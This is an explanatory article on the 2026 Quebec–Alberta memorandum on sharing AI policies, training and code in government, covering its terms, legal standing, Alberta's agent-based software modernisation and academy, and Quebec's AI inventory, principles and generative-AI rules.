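# The 2026 Quebec–Alberta agreement on artificial intelligence in government

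## What did Quebec and Alberta sign in July 2026?

The Operational Cooperation Agreement in the Field of Artificial Intelligence is a five-year agreement between the Canadian provinces of Quebec and Alberta on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in public administration. Three ministers signed it in Quebec City on July 14, 2026. Nate Glubish, minister of technology and innovation, signed for Alberta. Quebec's signatories were France-Élaine Duranceau, head of the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (MCN), the ministry for cybersecurity and digital technology, and Jean Boulet, the minister responsible for Canadian relations (Quebec's relations with the other governments in Canada). The agreement provides no funding, but the provinces are to exchange policies, training material and in some cases software, and to look for projects to try together.

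Neither government appears to have published the text, and Quebec does not seem to have issued its own press release. Most of what is public about the agreement therefore comes from Alberta's summary in *Alberta and Quebec join forces to put AI to work* (2026), a press release issued the same day. The rest comes from press reports. Glorieux-Stryckman (2026) covered the signing for The Canadian Press, the national news agency, in *Quebec and Alberta announce plan to work together to deploy AI in government*, and the version carried by the radio station CKOM includes a telephone interview with Duranceau. *Alberta and Québec partner on AI in government*, from the technology publication BetaKit, gives the same signatories and main terms but attributes its information about software to Alberta.

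### Two administrations and a common table

Canada's ten provinces run most of the public services that people deal with directly, such as hospitals, schools and social assistance. Each province has its own civil service and its own software. Quebec's administration works in French and Alberta's in English. If a ministry in Edmonton, Alberta's capital, builds a program to sort applications, a ministry in Quebec City with similar applications can use it only if someone arranges to transfer it.

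The provinces already had a forum for arranging such agreements. Federal, provincial and territorial ministers responsible for digital government meet at a yearly symposium, and between meetings their deputy ministers, the senior civil servants who run the ministries, work through their own forum, called a table. The Institute for Citizen-Centred Service's *DM Table on Cyber Security, Digital, Artificial Intelligence (CSDAI)* lists responsible use of AI among the table's priorities, along with cybersecurity, secure data exchange and dealings with vendors. The institute organises the meetings and keeps the records.

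The ministers had been moving towards shared software for some time. At their September 2024 meeting, they agreed to tell one another where their governments use AI, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Digital Trust and Cyber Security Priorities Discussed at Annual Meeting* (2024). A year later, in Kananaskis, Alberta, they pledged to "share open-source technology so that every government in Canada has interoperable tools", meaning tools that work with one another, according to the Canadian Intergovernmental Conference Secretariat's communiqué, *2025 Federal, Provincial and Territorial Ministers' Symposium on Digital Trust and Cyber Security* (2025). Glubish and Gilles Bélanger, then Quebec's minister, both contributed statements to the communiqué.

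Quebec and Alberta had promised, in general terms, to share software ten months before they signed anything with each other. The new agreement adds a small committee and a work plan, and gives each province one partner to deal with instead of many. This may matter more than it sounds, because a pledge made by a large group of governments gives no particular official a reason to contact another.

Duranceau told The Canadian Press, in an interview carried by CKOM, that the two provinces had been talking about AI since 2022 and that the agreement made the partnership "official". Quebec hosted the first of the ministers' symposiums that year, as Éric Caire, its minister at the time, later recalled in the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador release. Under a cabinet order from Publications du Québec, the province's official publisher, Caire was to lead Quebec's delegation to a ministers' meeting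 on June 17, 2022. The bilateral talks may well have started around that meeting, though no public account appears to link the two.

### What the provinces agreed to share

According to the Government of Alberta, the provinces will share their AI strategies, policies and governance approaches. Governance here covers the rules on who may use which tool, for what purpose, and who is responsible for the result. The provinces will also pool training materials and other resources for preparing their workforces. "Where it makes sense", they will share source code (the human-readable instructions that make up a program, which others can adapt), tools and documentation.

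The condition applies only to the software, the part of the agreement on which large savings would depend. Duranceau argues for the agreement on the grounds that each government can draw on what the other has already developed "rather than starting from scratch". A strategy document saves the receiving province some drafting and a training course saves somewhat more, but working code could save months of development. Yet either province can decline to share code, case by case, without breaking any promise it is known to have made. It is also unclear from the published terms who judges whether sharing makes sense, though presumably the province that owns the tool does.

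BetaKit was more cautious than Alberta, reporting that code and tools could pass between the governments "in some circumstances". In the CKOM interview, Duranceau said the provinces could share an Alberta tool that helps with budget authorisations and a Quebec tool that finds cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Duranceau also suggested trading ideas on staff training, where Quebec is teaching employees to use Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Neither minister publicly committed to sharing a particular program.

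Quebec may be able to share its vulnerability finder without the new agreement. At Kananaskis, the federal, provincial and territorial governments signed a separate cybersecurity agreement. According to the Canadian Intergovernmental Conference Secretariat, it makes it easier for them to share threat intelligence in real time, along with cybersecurity tools and services. The budget tool is a better test of what the July 2026 agreement makes possible, because it is ordinary administrative software and the general pledge is the only multilateral arrangement that covers it.

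### The steering committee

A steering committee of two people from each province is to guide the work. The Government of Alberta assigns it three tasks: to develop a shared work plan, identify opportunities for joint pilot projects, and report on progress to the ministers. A pilot project is a small trial to show whether a tool deserves wider use.

On July 14 the ministers agreed on the kinds of things the provinces might exchange and left the committee to work out where collaboration would be most useful. The committee has two members from each province, so neither province can outvote the other, and an item presumably enters the work plan only if both want it there. This protects each province from unwelcome requests, but it also lets either one easily keep the plan short.

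The committee is to identify pilot projects, but running one requires a ministry with a suitable problem and staff who can spend time on it, and the published terms give the committee neither. The provinces do not appear to have announced who sits on the committee, how often it meets or when the work plan is due. The committee reports to the ministers, who can change within the five-year term.

### Five years, sixty days, no money

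The agreement lasts five years, until July 2031 if the term began with the signing. Either province can end it earlier with 60 days' written notice, and the published terms include no requirement to give a reason.

The agreement also "includes no financial engagement", according to The Canadian Press, which uses "engagement" in its French sense of a commitment. Neither province has promised under the agreement to pay the other or to set money aside for joint work. Existing budgets have to cover the hours of the officials who meet and of the programmers who would adapt a borrowed tool. A photo caption with the story by Glorieux-Stryckman identifies Duranceau as president of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees Quebec's spending.

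There is a reasonable case for starting without a cost-sharing formula. Officials can begin trading documents before the two treasuries agree on one, and a province that gains nothing from the arrangement has lost little. More ambitious projects are harder, because if a tool needs translation, new security checks or connections to different databases, the agreement leaves the ministry that wants it to pay for the work.

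### What a memorandum of understanding binds anyone to

The document is called an agreement in its title, but the Government of Alberta introduces it as a memorandum of understanding, which is a written statement of what parties intend to do together and is usually not enforceable in court. To decide whether a document is legally binding, courts generally look beyond its label to its wording and to whether the parties meant to create legal obligations.

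Some governments state in the agreement itself whether it is legally binding. The Government of Ontario's *Economic cooperation memorandum of understanding* with Alberta, which the two premiers signed on June 1, 2025, covers trade and the movement of workers between the provinces. Its last clause says the memorandum is "not legally binding" and creates no legal, equitable or financial rights, obligations or liabilities for either side. The rest of the text uses verbs consistent with that clause. The provinces undertake to "explore" easier ways of doing business, to "encourage" other provinces to follow them, and to "strive" to ensure that each accepts goods the other has approved.

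It is not publicly known whether the Quebec–Alberta agreement on AI has a clause of this kind. The known terms are mixed evidence of whether it is legally binding. A fixed term and a notice period are usual in contracts, and a party would have little need to give 60 days' notice before leaving an agreement that did not bind it. But drafters also put such clauses into non-binding memoranda for the sake of good order, and lawyers do not write "where it makes sense" into a duty they expect a court to enforce.

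Whether the agreement is binding may matter little in practice. If it were fully binding and Quebec refused to share a piece of code, Alberta would have no unpaid sum to claim and, under the known terms, no missed deadline to cite. It would have to persuade a judge that sharing that code "made sense", and Quebec could end the whole agreement within two months.

The remaining effects are political and administrative. Ministers who signed the agreement publicly can expect questions about it from journalists, opposition members and each other. A civil servant in Edmonton who wants to spend an afternoon explaining a system to colleagues in Quebec City can now cite a signed document to show that this is part of the job. That permission is useful, but it depends on ministers staying interested.

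### Why two Quebec ministers signed

Quebec law very likely explains why Boulet signed, even though the minister responsible for Canadian relations does not run the government's computer systems. Under section 3.8 of the Québec Official Publisher's *Act respecting the Ministère du Conseil exécutif* (2023), the law on the premier's department, a "Canadian intergovernmental agreement" is valid only if the cabinet approves it and the minister in charge of intergovernmental affairs signs it or authorises someone else to sign. The cabinet assigned that role to the minister responsible for Canadian relations in January 2025, through *Décret 67-2025* (2025), in the Gazette officielle du Québec.

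Section 3.6.2 of the law defines such agreements broadly, as any agreement between the Quebec government and another government in Canada, where either side may be represented by a department or agency. The definition does not exclude agreements that involve no money, and it does not mention legal force. An arrangement between MCN and an Alberta ministry seems to fit well within it. Section 3.9 normally also requires the signature of any other minister who has the legal power to make such agreements, which would explain why there are two Quebec names and only one from Alberta.

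Validity in this sense means that Quebec entered into the agreement properly. It does not turn a statement of intentions into a contract that Alberta could enforce.

Cabinet approval ordinarily leaves a record. For example, the cabinet classed a farm-policy accord with the federal government as a Canadian intergovernmental agreement and cited section 3.8 in an order from Publications du Québec. No equivalent order for the AI agreement appears to be public. Under section 3.13 of the Québec Official Publisher text, the cabinet may also exempt an agreement, or a class of agreements, from these rules. However, a full exemption would have removed the legal need for Boulet to sign, so the signature suggests that the ordinary procedure applied at least in part.

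If it did, a copy should be in a registry called the bureau des ententes, where outsiders could in principle ask for it. The law requires the government to deposit the original or a true copy of every Canadian intergovernmental agreement there. The Secrétariat du Québec aux relations canadiennes also has a public search page, *Search Canadian Intergovernmental Agreements*, for agreements signed since 1922, but its menu of years ends at 2022, so a 2026 agreement could take a while to appear there.

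### What the known terms leave out

The published terms set no targets, such as a number of tools to exchange, an amount to save, or a processing time to shorten. Glubish's remark in the Government of Alberta release about building applications at "up to 95 per cent less cost" describes Alberta's own projects, and neither government has presented that figure as a goal for the joint work.

Some memoranda between Canadian governments are more exacting than the Quebec–Alberta agreement. On November 27, 2025, the federal government and Alberta signed one on energy. It gave them until April 1, 2026 to negotiate a further agreement on a single process for assessing major projects, according to the preamble to the Government of Canada's *Co-operation Agreement on Environmental and Impact Assessment*. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada announced the signing on April 2 in *Alberta and Canada sign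 co-operation agreement to accelerate major project assessments* (2026). The deadline made it easy to check whether the governments had delivered. The nearest equivalent in the AI agreement is the steering committee's work plan, which has no known due date.

There is also no known duty to report to the public. The committee answers to ministers, and the published terms do not require them to share what they hear with their legislatures or anyone else. No joint project had a name at the signing. Anyone checking in 2028 whether the agreement had produced anything might have to rely on announcements, which governments tend to make when they have good news.

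Alberta's account of the 2026 agreement also lacks two assurances that Quebec gave about an earlier agreement. In September 2023, the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique announced a collaboration with British Columbia on digital identity, the electronic means people use to prove who they are to a government service. The ministry said that the two governments would exchange no personal information about citizens and that other Canadian governments could join.

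The omission of terms on personal information probably matters little at first, because the provinces can share policies, course materials and source code without sharing anyone's records. It would matter more if a joint pilot project needed real case files to test a tool. Other provinces can sign similar agreements, but the published terms give them no way to join this one.

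## What does Alberta have to share?

Much of what Alberta could offer Quebec was already public when the ministers signed. Eight days earlier, on July 6, 2026, the province had published the Velocity White Papers, 21 papers on modernising legacy systems with AI agents. A legacy system is old software that a government still depends on and finds costly to change. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out the steps of a task using software tools. Janak Alford, Alberta's deputy minister of technology and innovation, discussed the papers in *The Government AI Playbook That's Saving $2M a Week*, a podcast from the IT advisory firm Info-Tech. Alford said the accompanying code carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and reuse it without asking.

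Quebec therefore did not need an agreement to get the papers or that code. The agreement could still give it anything Alberta has kept back, and time with the people who know how the tools work. It is unclear how much Alberta has kept back. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Alberta wants to be a model for government AI*, published by the business news site The Logic, that the province had released its whole set of tools, but Alford described the release as a subset and said more tools were coming.

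### The Velocity White Papers

Reading all the papers takes about five hours. Alberta recorded a narration of each one and published them in French and English, so civil servants in Quebec City can start without waiting for a translation. Alford told Info-Tech that staff who want to write a paper must describe something they have already done, in enough detail for a competent developer elsewhere to reproduce it.

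The first few papers explain why the province wanted a new method. When Alford took the job, about a year and a half before the interview, the ministry calculated that modernising every application once would take around 130 years at its existing pace.

The papers then set out four approaches. In the "AI garage", agents repair and update an existing program. In the "AI factory", they build new programs to a common pattern. The third approach reduces all of a ministry's programs to a smaller set of shared modules that the government owns. The fourth is for several years from now, when people would send their own AI agents to renew a licence or file a form, and government agents would deal with them.

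Alberta has examples of the first two in use, but the third is still a plan. One ministry runs 185 legacy applications, which the province wants to replace with 16, according to *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026), a case study by Anthropic, the American company whose Claude models Alberta uses for much of the work. Alford would eventually like agents to rebuild a whole ministry's software in a week, and to start again the next week if the result is poor.

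### Finding out what the old code does

The method starts with an inventory. Alford's ministry maintains about 1,280 applications for 27 provincial ministries and had never systematically reviewed the security of most of them. According to Anthropic, around 50 agents worked in parallel for about 20 hours and covered 466 million lines of code. A rules engine, ordinary software that looks for known patterns, first flagged suspicious passages. The agents then reviewed the flags and cited the exact file and line for each finding so a developer could check it.

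That is about 130 lines per second for each agent, so the models probably read closely only the passages the rules engine had flagged. If so, the scan could have missed flaws that matched no known pattern. But Anthropic reports that the scan found problems conventional scanning tools had missed, which suggests that the second stage was useful.

A team can repair a program from a list of its flaws, but to replace it, they also have to know what it does. The people who wrote it may have retired, and its documentation may be incomplete. Alford calls this a compression problem, and one of the papers deals with it. Agents have to reduce a huge body of code to a specification short enough for another agent to build from. The new program will probably lack whatever the specification leaves out. An odd-looking rule in an old benefits system may be a mistake or the result of a court ruling, and the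 code alone may not show which.

### Building and testing the replacement

Agents need the government's rules in a form they can use before they write anything. The ministry therefore turned Alberta's standards for privacy, record-keeping, access, security and website appearance into templates and instructions for the agents. Alford told Info-Tech that only about 40 per cent of what human teams built complied with the standards on first release, compared with 99 per cent of what the agents built. Part of the reason may be that no developer can keep in mind policy that would fill about 1,000 pages.

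The figures come from the ministry itself and measure compliance with written standards. A program could meet every standard and still be awkward for caseworkers to use.

Three tools carry a project through the factory:

- Pronghorn helps a team choose its standards and specifications and design the new program.
- Nexus lets agents put the program into operation. A developer can write "publish this app", and an agent packages it, gives it a database, sets up monitoring and places it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing.
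- The Velocity Game Engine tracks the project. It works a little like snakes and ladders, in that agents advance as they solve problems and can lose points and fall back.

Testing happens throughout. According to Anthropic, if an old system has no automated tests, Claude writes them before changing anything, because otherwise nobody could confirm that a repair was safe. One agent, called the red team, probes the application from outside as an attacker would. A blue-team agent compares the application's defences with an international security standard and writes a plan that lists the files to fix. Other agents check the quality of the code and the clarity of the text the public will see. Each pass covers about 95 security controls.

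Human engineers review and approve every patch before it goes into service. Anthropic does not say how long they spend on each patch or how many they reject. Those figures would help another government decide how many engineers it needs. An agent can produce repairs much faster than a person can read them, so if the number of engineers stays the same, they will either delay the work or start approving patches with less care.

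### Moving the records

Replacing a system also means moving its records, such as case files, payments and addresses, from the old database to the new one. Alford told Info-Tech that the ministry had done its modernisation work without giving AI any access to personal or health data. The agents worked on the code of systems in development. This protects privacy, but someone has to transfer the records another way, and neither Alford nor Anthropic explains how.

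Quebec's members of the steering committee would do well to ask early about problems with old data. Old databases often contain duplicates, blank fields and codes that only long-serving staff understand, so a new program can pass all its tests on invented data and then fail on the real records.

### A subsidy portal and a property register

In one example from the papers, an Alberta developer spent five months writing a Java program that the government still uses about 25 years later. The same developer rebuilt it in five days while attending the province's AI academy, Alford told Info-Tech. Anthropic describes what appears to be the same program as a portal for a subsidy programme, and says the rebuild took four to five days.

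This is an impressive result, but the developer could skip the hardest part of the method because they had written the original and already knew what it was supposed to do. Neither account makes clear whether the new version has replaced the old one or was an exercise.

A better-documented case is PRISM, a pair of systems for Alberta's Ministry of Infrastructure. One tracks about 4,000 government properties, and the other tracks the budgets and schedules of more than 500 construction projects. Minister Glubish writes in *They Said It Would Cost $54 Million. We Said "No Thanks."* that the province had tried and failed three times since 2016 to replace the old systems. Some employees worked full-time copying and pasting information from one part of the old software into another.

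The work began in June 2025. Infrastructure staff had recorded more than 50 hours of video showing every screen and task in the old systems. The developers used Google's Gemini model to analyse the images and produce requirements, descriptions of how users move through each task, and data models. In a conventional project, consultants would have watched the recordings and interviewed staff, which Glubish says takes months.

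The team then used AI to study the old code, draft designs and write routine parts of the program. The team sometimes built prototypes during calls with future users. New versions came out every two weeks, and more than 170 employees chose to attend the progress meetings. Cohen McLeod, the project's director, told Glubish that "AI makes development a lot faster, but not on everything", because the team kept finding work it had to do by hand.

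Ten months after the start, 643 employees were using the two systems. Glubish puts the saving at 95 per cent. The team still had to build the finance features that would replace the last spreadsheets, and it had found two more legacy systems to retire.

PRISM is good evidence that a small team with AI tools can put a working system into daily use, though the fortnightly meetings may have contributed as much as the models did. PRISM is weaker evidence about services to the public, such as social assistance, where an error could leave someone without rent money. Its records mainly concern buildings and budgets, and its users are government employees who can report faults to the developers.

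### The Alberta AI Academy

In September 2025, Alberta launched the Alberta AI Academy, a free training platform designed for public servants but open to everyone. Its courses range from writing prompts, the instructions a user gives an AI model, to delivering complete applications. People take them online in their own time or attend virtual classes. A third level opened on May 13, 2026, free to Alberta's public servants and its partners in other Canadian governments, according to Glubish in *Alberta Built Open-Source AI Tools to Help Canadians Follow Public Money*. Quebec's government employees could presumably have enrolled two months before the agreement.

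According to the Government of Alberta, the academy had trained more than 2,000 Alberta public servants by July 14, and more than 15,000 people across Canada had used the platform. In July, Alford gave Info-Tech figures of about 3,000 public servants formally trained by the end of the month and 17,000 people who had taken courses online. The 3,000 are roughly a tenth of Alberta's public servants, who number about 30,000. Alford expected both totals to at least triple by the end of 2026.

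These figures show reach, but they may count someone who opened one lesson the same as someone who finished the whole programme. Earlier in the year, Glubish wrote that 1,700 employees had "enrolled in or completed" the training, a figure that does not separate the two groups.

There is much less evidence that people work differently after the courses. The developer who rebuilt the 25-year-old program did it at the academy, but had also written the original in Java and so was not a typical student. At the Ministry of Infrastructure, a few PRISM users with no software background began using a prototyping tool to sketch the screens they wanted. Glubish cites this as a sign of changing habits but does not say whether they had taken the courses.

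Alford's experience with an earlier group suggests some caution about the totals. Before the ministry settled on its method, it took about 5 per cent of its workforce off other duties to explore AI tools full time. Some went back to their old jobs because the work did not suit them, and others needed more training. Alford told Info-Tech that roughly 5 to 10 per cent of people who get the more advanced tools become good enough to teach others. If the same held for the academy's 3,000 public servants, 150 to 300 of them would reach that level, which would still be a useful number for a government of Alberta's size.

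The courses are probably the easiest of Alberta's assets for Quebec to borrow. An employee can try them without access to Alberta's systems, and a trainer can adapt the exercises. Before copying the academy on a large scale, Quebec might ask Alberta to compare how long a team takes to do the same task before and after its members attend.

### Copilot, Gemini and the rules for using them

Alberta also gives its staff two commercial generative AI assistants, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, which produce text, code or images on request. Alford told Info-Tech that most of the province's public servants now have an enterprise licence for an AI tool. Some licence holders may not use the tool.

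The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that keeps a catalogue of AI policies, describes Alberta's approach as "train-then-enable", in which employees take training before they get the tool. Some of the Copilot assistants answer from documents in SharePoint, the Microsoft system where the government stores its files. Alberta is also setting up language models on its own computers to answer questions about legislation and procedures. These use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant passages in approved documents and the model writes an answer from them. An employee can check the answer against its source, although the answer may still misstate the passage.

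Alberta has built its own assistant, Albert, which resembles Copilot. When a user marks a task as sensitive, Albert sends it to a government-run computing cluster instead of to an outside company's servers. This could interest Quebec more than another Copilot licence, which either government can buy from Microsoft.

Alford does not expect the standard assistants to transform the civil service, and told Info-Tech that the large gains come from tools a government builds around its own work. The habit Alford recommends most strongly is recording a transcript of each meeting and having AI turn it into a list of actions. Alford's teams delete the transcripts after 48 hours. The ministry has not given every employee Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because inexperienced users could fill the government with insecure applications. Employees who want to experiment can use a sandbox.

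The Government of Alberta's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2025) predates most of the other work Alberta could share. Alford approved it on May 1, 2025 and set the next review for May 2026. Glubish describes the policy as binding on every AI system the government uses, with requirements on security, privacy, accuracy and accountability. Alford both approved the rules and leads the ministry that builds many of the tools they govern. This arrangement is common for technical policies and has the advantage that the author understands the technology, but it also gives a second government a reason to read the policy critically before adopting it.

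### The budget tool and the search for spending errors

Little is publicly known about the budget-authorisation tool that Duranceau suggested sharing. The minister did not name it, and neither Alberta's release on the agreement nor Alford's interview mentions such a tool. It might check whether a request fits within a ministry's approved budget, or prepare the paperwork for the official who decides. A tool that recommends approval could influence the official's judgement, whereas one that prepares files would leave that judgement to the official.

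The closest match that Alberta has described publicly is TRACE, a programme that uses AI to follow public money and flag patterns for auditors and ministers to examine. Glubish explains in some detail how it works. TRACE is probably not the tool Duranceau meant, because it analyses records of money already spent, but it shows how Alberta tries to keep AI from getting financial figures wrong.

Alberta released three of its components in April 2026, also under the MIT licence. One matches different spellings of the same organisation's name. The University of Alberta, for example, appears under about 76 spellings in the federal grants file, and its total will be wrong unless they are grouped. Another applies the arithmetic rules on Canada's charity tax form. The same work found a typing error by a small Ontario church, which had reported $5.2 billion in charitable activities on revenue of about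 $62,000.

In the third component, agents check each other's work. One agent divides a question into smaller tasks and gives them to specialist agents, which query the data and draft an answer. A separate agent then repeats the analysis from the beginning. If the results agree, the finding goes forward; otherwise, a person reviews them.

Using two agents should catch many random errors. It is less reliable when both misapply a rule in the same way, which is more likely if they run on the same model. Alberta's ordinary arithmetic checks are a sensible addition because they don't depend on how the agents interpret the rules. However, they would not catch a budget request whose figures add up but whose purpose falls outside the programme meant to fund it.

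### Money for Amii

Alberta has also committed $50 million over five years to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), an AI research institute in Edmonton. According to Calgary Tech Journal's *Alberta signs AI deal with Quebec as provincial momentum builds*, the money is meant to speed up the use of AI in public services and industry. The share for public services is not clear from the announcement.

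The grant is separate from the agreement with Quebec and gives Quebec no claim on the institute's time. Quebec could still benefit indirectly if Amii's researchers evaluated one of the ministry's tools, because it would then have an assessment from people who had not built the tool.

### What outsiders make of the programme

*The Practical Guide for an AI Revolution in Canadian Government* (Cioran, 2026) is the most detailed favourable review of the papers. Cole Cioran, a managing partner at Info-Tech, calls them the first "defensible, in-production blueprint" for a public service that works with AI agents. Info-Tech received the papers before their release, and Alberta quoted Cioran in its announcement, which appears in AWNA's *Alberta sets North American standard for AI* along with praise from Anthropic and Google. The firm also took part in the province's July 28 symposium presenting the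 papers, according to *Province showcases AI approach at symposium* (Swensrude, 2026). Cioran knows the subject well, but the review is not an independent audit.

The review is most useful where it discusses limits. Cioran reports that Alberta expects to use more computing than its contracts cover and cannot get new infrastructure quickly enough. Quebec could copy the method for free but would still have to pay for computing and access to models, most likely from American suppliers. Cioran also argues that once agents make software cheap to write, the hard part for an institution is adopting, governing and trusting it, and calls applications that nobody has absorbed "inventory".

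Public Sector Network's *AI in Motion* summarises a discussion among people from Alberta's public sector. Participants were enthusiastic about joining up services, but they had doubts about privacy and wanted people to stay involved in decisions. They also worried about colleagues who had become "craftsmen" of the old systems and whose future was uncertain. Alford addressed similar worries in the interview with Info-Tech, saying that the ministry wants to remove tasks people dislike, such as retyping paper forms, and does not aim to automate teams out of existence.

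Alford estimates that the ministry has made well over 1,000 applications in little more than a year, most of them prototypes. Few reach the public, and critics have called this a 90 per cent failure rate. Alford replies that a prototype may cost $17 and take two hours, which is less than it would cost to have ten people meet and discuss the idea.

That is a fair defence of experimenting, but the steering committee needs to know which applications are finished, who maintains them and whether Alberta can hand them over. Alford says the ministry deliberately does not keep a list of everything it has used AI on, so someone will probably have to draw up a catalogue before Quebec can choose anything.

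## What does Quebec have to share?

Quebec already has a catalogue of public-sector AI projects, which Alberta lacks. Its public bodies (ministries, agencies, hospital networks, schools and other provincial organisations) must declare their AI projects to the MCN every year. The province also has detailed rules on how those bodies may use AI. It has less finished software to share, and its best-documented experiments ended without a product in service.

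### An inventory of AI projects

Éric Caire, then the minister, created the inventory by ministerial order on February 28, 2024. The public version lists each project's name, type, status, associated benefits and responsible body. *Public portrait of the uses of AI in the Quebec public administration*, from the Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Affairs (MCN), is the official description.

Public bodies had 168 AI initiatives in October 2024 and 258 in June 2025, a rise of 54 per cent, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CTV News. Some later coverage wrongly places this rise in spring 2026, but the report dates from February 2026, so its "last June" means June 2025. Jonathan Kelly, an assistant deputy minister at the MCN, told The Canadian Press that public bodies had declared at least 434 projects as of June 2026. Le Journal de Joliette published the interview in August under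 the title *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire*.

| Date of count | AI initiatives | Public bodies reporting them | Average per body |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 168 | 65 | 2.6 |
| June 2025 | 258 | 83 | 3.1 |
| June 2026 | at least 434 | 156 | 2.8 |

The number of reporting bodies almost doubled in the last of these years, while the average per body fell slightly. The latest rise therefore comes mainly from bodies that had not reported before. Some of them may have been using AI for years before declaring it.

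The MCN told The Canadian Press that clearer rules had also made public bodies more confident about using AI. The principles it issued in June 2024 may have had that effect, but the stricter measures from December 2025 can't have contributed to the rise to 258, because they came six months after that count.

In the June 2025 figures, just over half of the initiatives were in operation, and 45 per cent were still in development. The ministry counts a system as "in production" even if a body is still deploying it or connecting it to other software, so some of the tools listed as in operation may have had few users.

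About a third of the initiatives (81) helped with planning, prediction or decisions. Assistants and conversational agents came next, with 68, followed by automation (36), image processing (27) and mapping (22). The health network had about a third of all initiatives, and colleges and universities had 58. Only 61 of all the initiatives, roughly a quarter, aimed to deliver services to citizens.

One of the prediction tools belongs to Quebec's Ministry of Education. It estimates the risk that pupils from Grade 6 to the last year of high school will drop out, and the factors behind that risk. The health ministry is piloting a model of how patients move through hospitals, to try to shorten emergency-room stays and the wait for a bed.

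Alberta's schools and hospitals have similar problems, so both tools could interest its government. But the inventory lists the benefits that public bodies associate with their projects, and they may only be hoping for these benefits. Before borrowing the dropout tool, Alberta's government would want to know whether schools acted on its predictions and whether more pupils stayed in school.

The public list also leaves out information that the steering committee would need. For security reasons, the MCN replaces the names of commercial products and suppliers with generic ones. Readers therefore can't tell whether a chatbot on the list is Quebec's own code, which Quebec could share, or a product that Alberta would have to license from Quebec's supplier.

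Ownership may be another obstacle. The MCN signed the agreement, but hospitals, colleges and universities run more than half of the projects in the June 2025 count, and a university could well decline to hand over software its own staff wrote. The ministry also may not know much about these tools. In January 2026, it received a request for any document on AI in the health network, including policy directions, and replied that it had none (MCN, *Demande d'accès aux documents*, 2026). Alberta would probably have to approach the health network directly.

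### A strategy near its end

Quebec's strategy for AI in public administration covers 2021 to 2026. Its nine objectives range from maintaining a dialogue with citizens to creating a suitable legal framework. The MCN's *Mesures clés 2024-2026* (2025) sets out the measures for the second half of the period.

Some of the measures concern how public bodies build and buy AI. By then the MCN had a laboratory with an AI development environment, and it planned to offer the resulting services to all public bodies through a shared development platform. It also wanted to add more AI products to its cloud broker's catalogue, from which public bodies can buy without a public call for tenders.

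Other measures concern the people affected by government AI. The ministry planned to make public bodies disclose when a service uses AI, and to propose a directive on automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that software makes wholly or partly. It postponed a consultation with citizens about AI in government, promised in the strategy's first phase, because an advisory council was already leading a broader public discussion.

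In July 2026, work on a new strategy was only starting, according to the MCN's *Les grandes tendances en transformation numérique dans les administrations publiques* (2026). The discussions covered generative AI, AI agents and "physical AI", which usually means robots and other machines. A new government then took office and by November was dismantling the ministry, as Boudreau (2026) reported in *Le PQ démantèle le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique*. The old strategy may well expire before Quebec has a new one.

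The old strategy is probably of limited use to Alberta because Quebec launched it before generative AI tools became widely available in late 2022. The next one could be more useful, because the agreement covers sharing strategies and Alberta's officials could comment on a draft while Quebec can still change it.

### Twelve principles, with examples

Quebec's rules on AI are in better shape. On December 3, 2025, the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2025) replaced the province's statement of principles with a new edition, the MCN's *Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). Most of its 12 principles, such as security, fairness, transparency and human oversight, are common in government AI policies. The new edition also includes sustainability and digital sovereignty, which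 is a government's control over the technology and data it depends on.

The most useful part for another province may be the examples. Each principle comes with at least one way for a public body to show that it complies:

- For security, it can obtain a written opinion from its information security officer.
- For efficiency, it can show in its business case that AI is essential to solving the problem or would improve a process.
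- For transparency, it can adopt a visual label that tells people when AI is providing a service or has written a government message.
- For human oversight, it can require someone to validate critical actions, install an emergency stop and track the system's decisions in real time.

The last example applies especially to AI agents, which Alberta uses far more than Quebec appears to. The provinces could exchange views on what should happen when an agent acts inside a live service. Under Quebec's principles, a public body remains fully responsible for what its systems do, even when they act on their own.

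These are only examples, and the means must be proportionate to the risk, so a public body has much discretion over what is enough, and a careless one could do too little while still nominally meeting the principles.

There is also a small legal obstacle to borrowing them. Quebec's statement is in French, and its copyright notice forbids translating or distributing it without permission from Publications du Québec, except for personal use, private study or non-commercial research. The licence on Alberta's code has no such restriction. Alberta would need to ask for permission, which Quebec would presumably give.

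### The 2025 suspension and the rules that replaced it

In its *Foire aux questions* (April 2025), the MCN explained that it had ordered Quebec's public bodies to stop integrating and testing virtual assistants that use generative AI, and to stop buying licences for them. The suspension lasted more than seven months, covering much of 2025. It was in force during the June 2025 count, so some of the assistants in the inventory may have been on hold.

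The suspension ended on December 5, 2025, when the government's chief information officer issued the MCN's *Mesures applicables lors de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2025). This is an instruction that public bodies have to follow. Before putting a generative AI system into use, a public body must:

- decide who can authorise the system, and document how it assesses each use;
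- identify the ethical, legal, security and data risks, and give someone a deadline for reducing them;
- carry out a privacy impact assessment, a written study of the risks to personal information, starting at the design stage;
- classify the data that the system will use, and limit its access to what each use requires;
- test the system, including with questions likely to produce false answers and requests it should refuse;
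- train the employees who will use it, and tell them which uses are allowed.

Once the system is running, the public body must check its performance periodically, keep qualified people supervising it and update the privacy assessment. Employees may not enter confidential information into consumer tools, such as the public online versions of Copilot and ChatGPT. If a system affects decisions about citizens or businesses, it must be able to provide clear explanations, and the public body should prefer an open model, one with at least some components that outsiders can examine and reuse.

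Quebec's public-sector privacy law already requires an assessment when an AI project involves personal information. The new measures go further and require one for every generative AI system, if only to confirm that it involves no personal information. This is a sensible precaution because employees can paste anything into these tools, though it adds paperwork to some harmless projects.

Public bodies had six months, until June 5, 2026, to phase in the measures, and the chief information officer can exempt a body in a particular situation. A guide from the Gouvernement du Québec (2025) turns the measures into concrete actions. The Secrétariat à la communication gouvernementale's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative en communication gouvernementale* sets out what government communicators may and may not do with AI.

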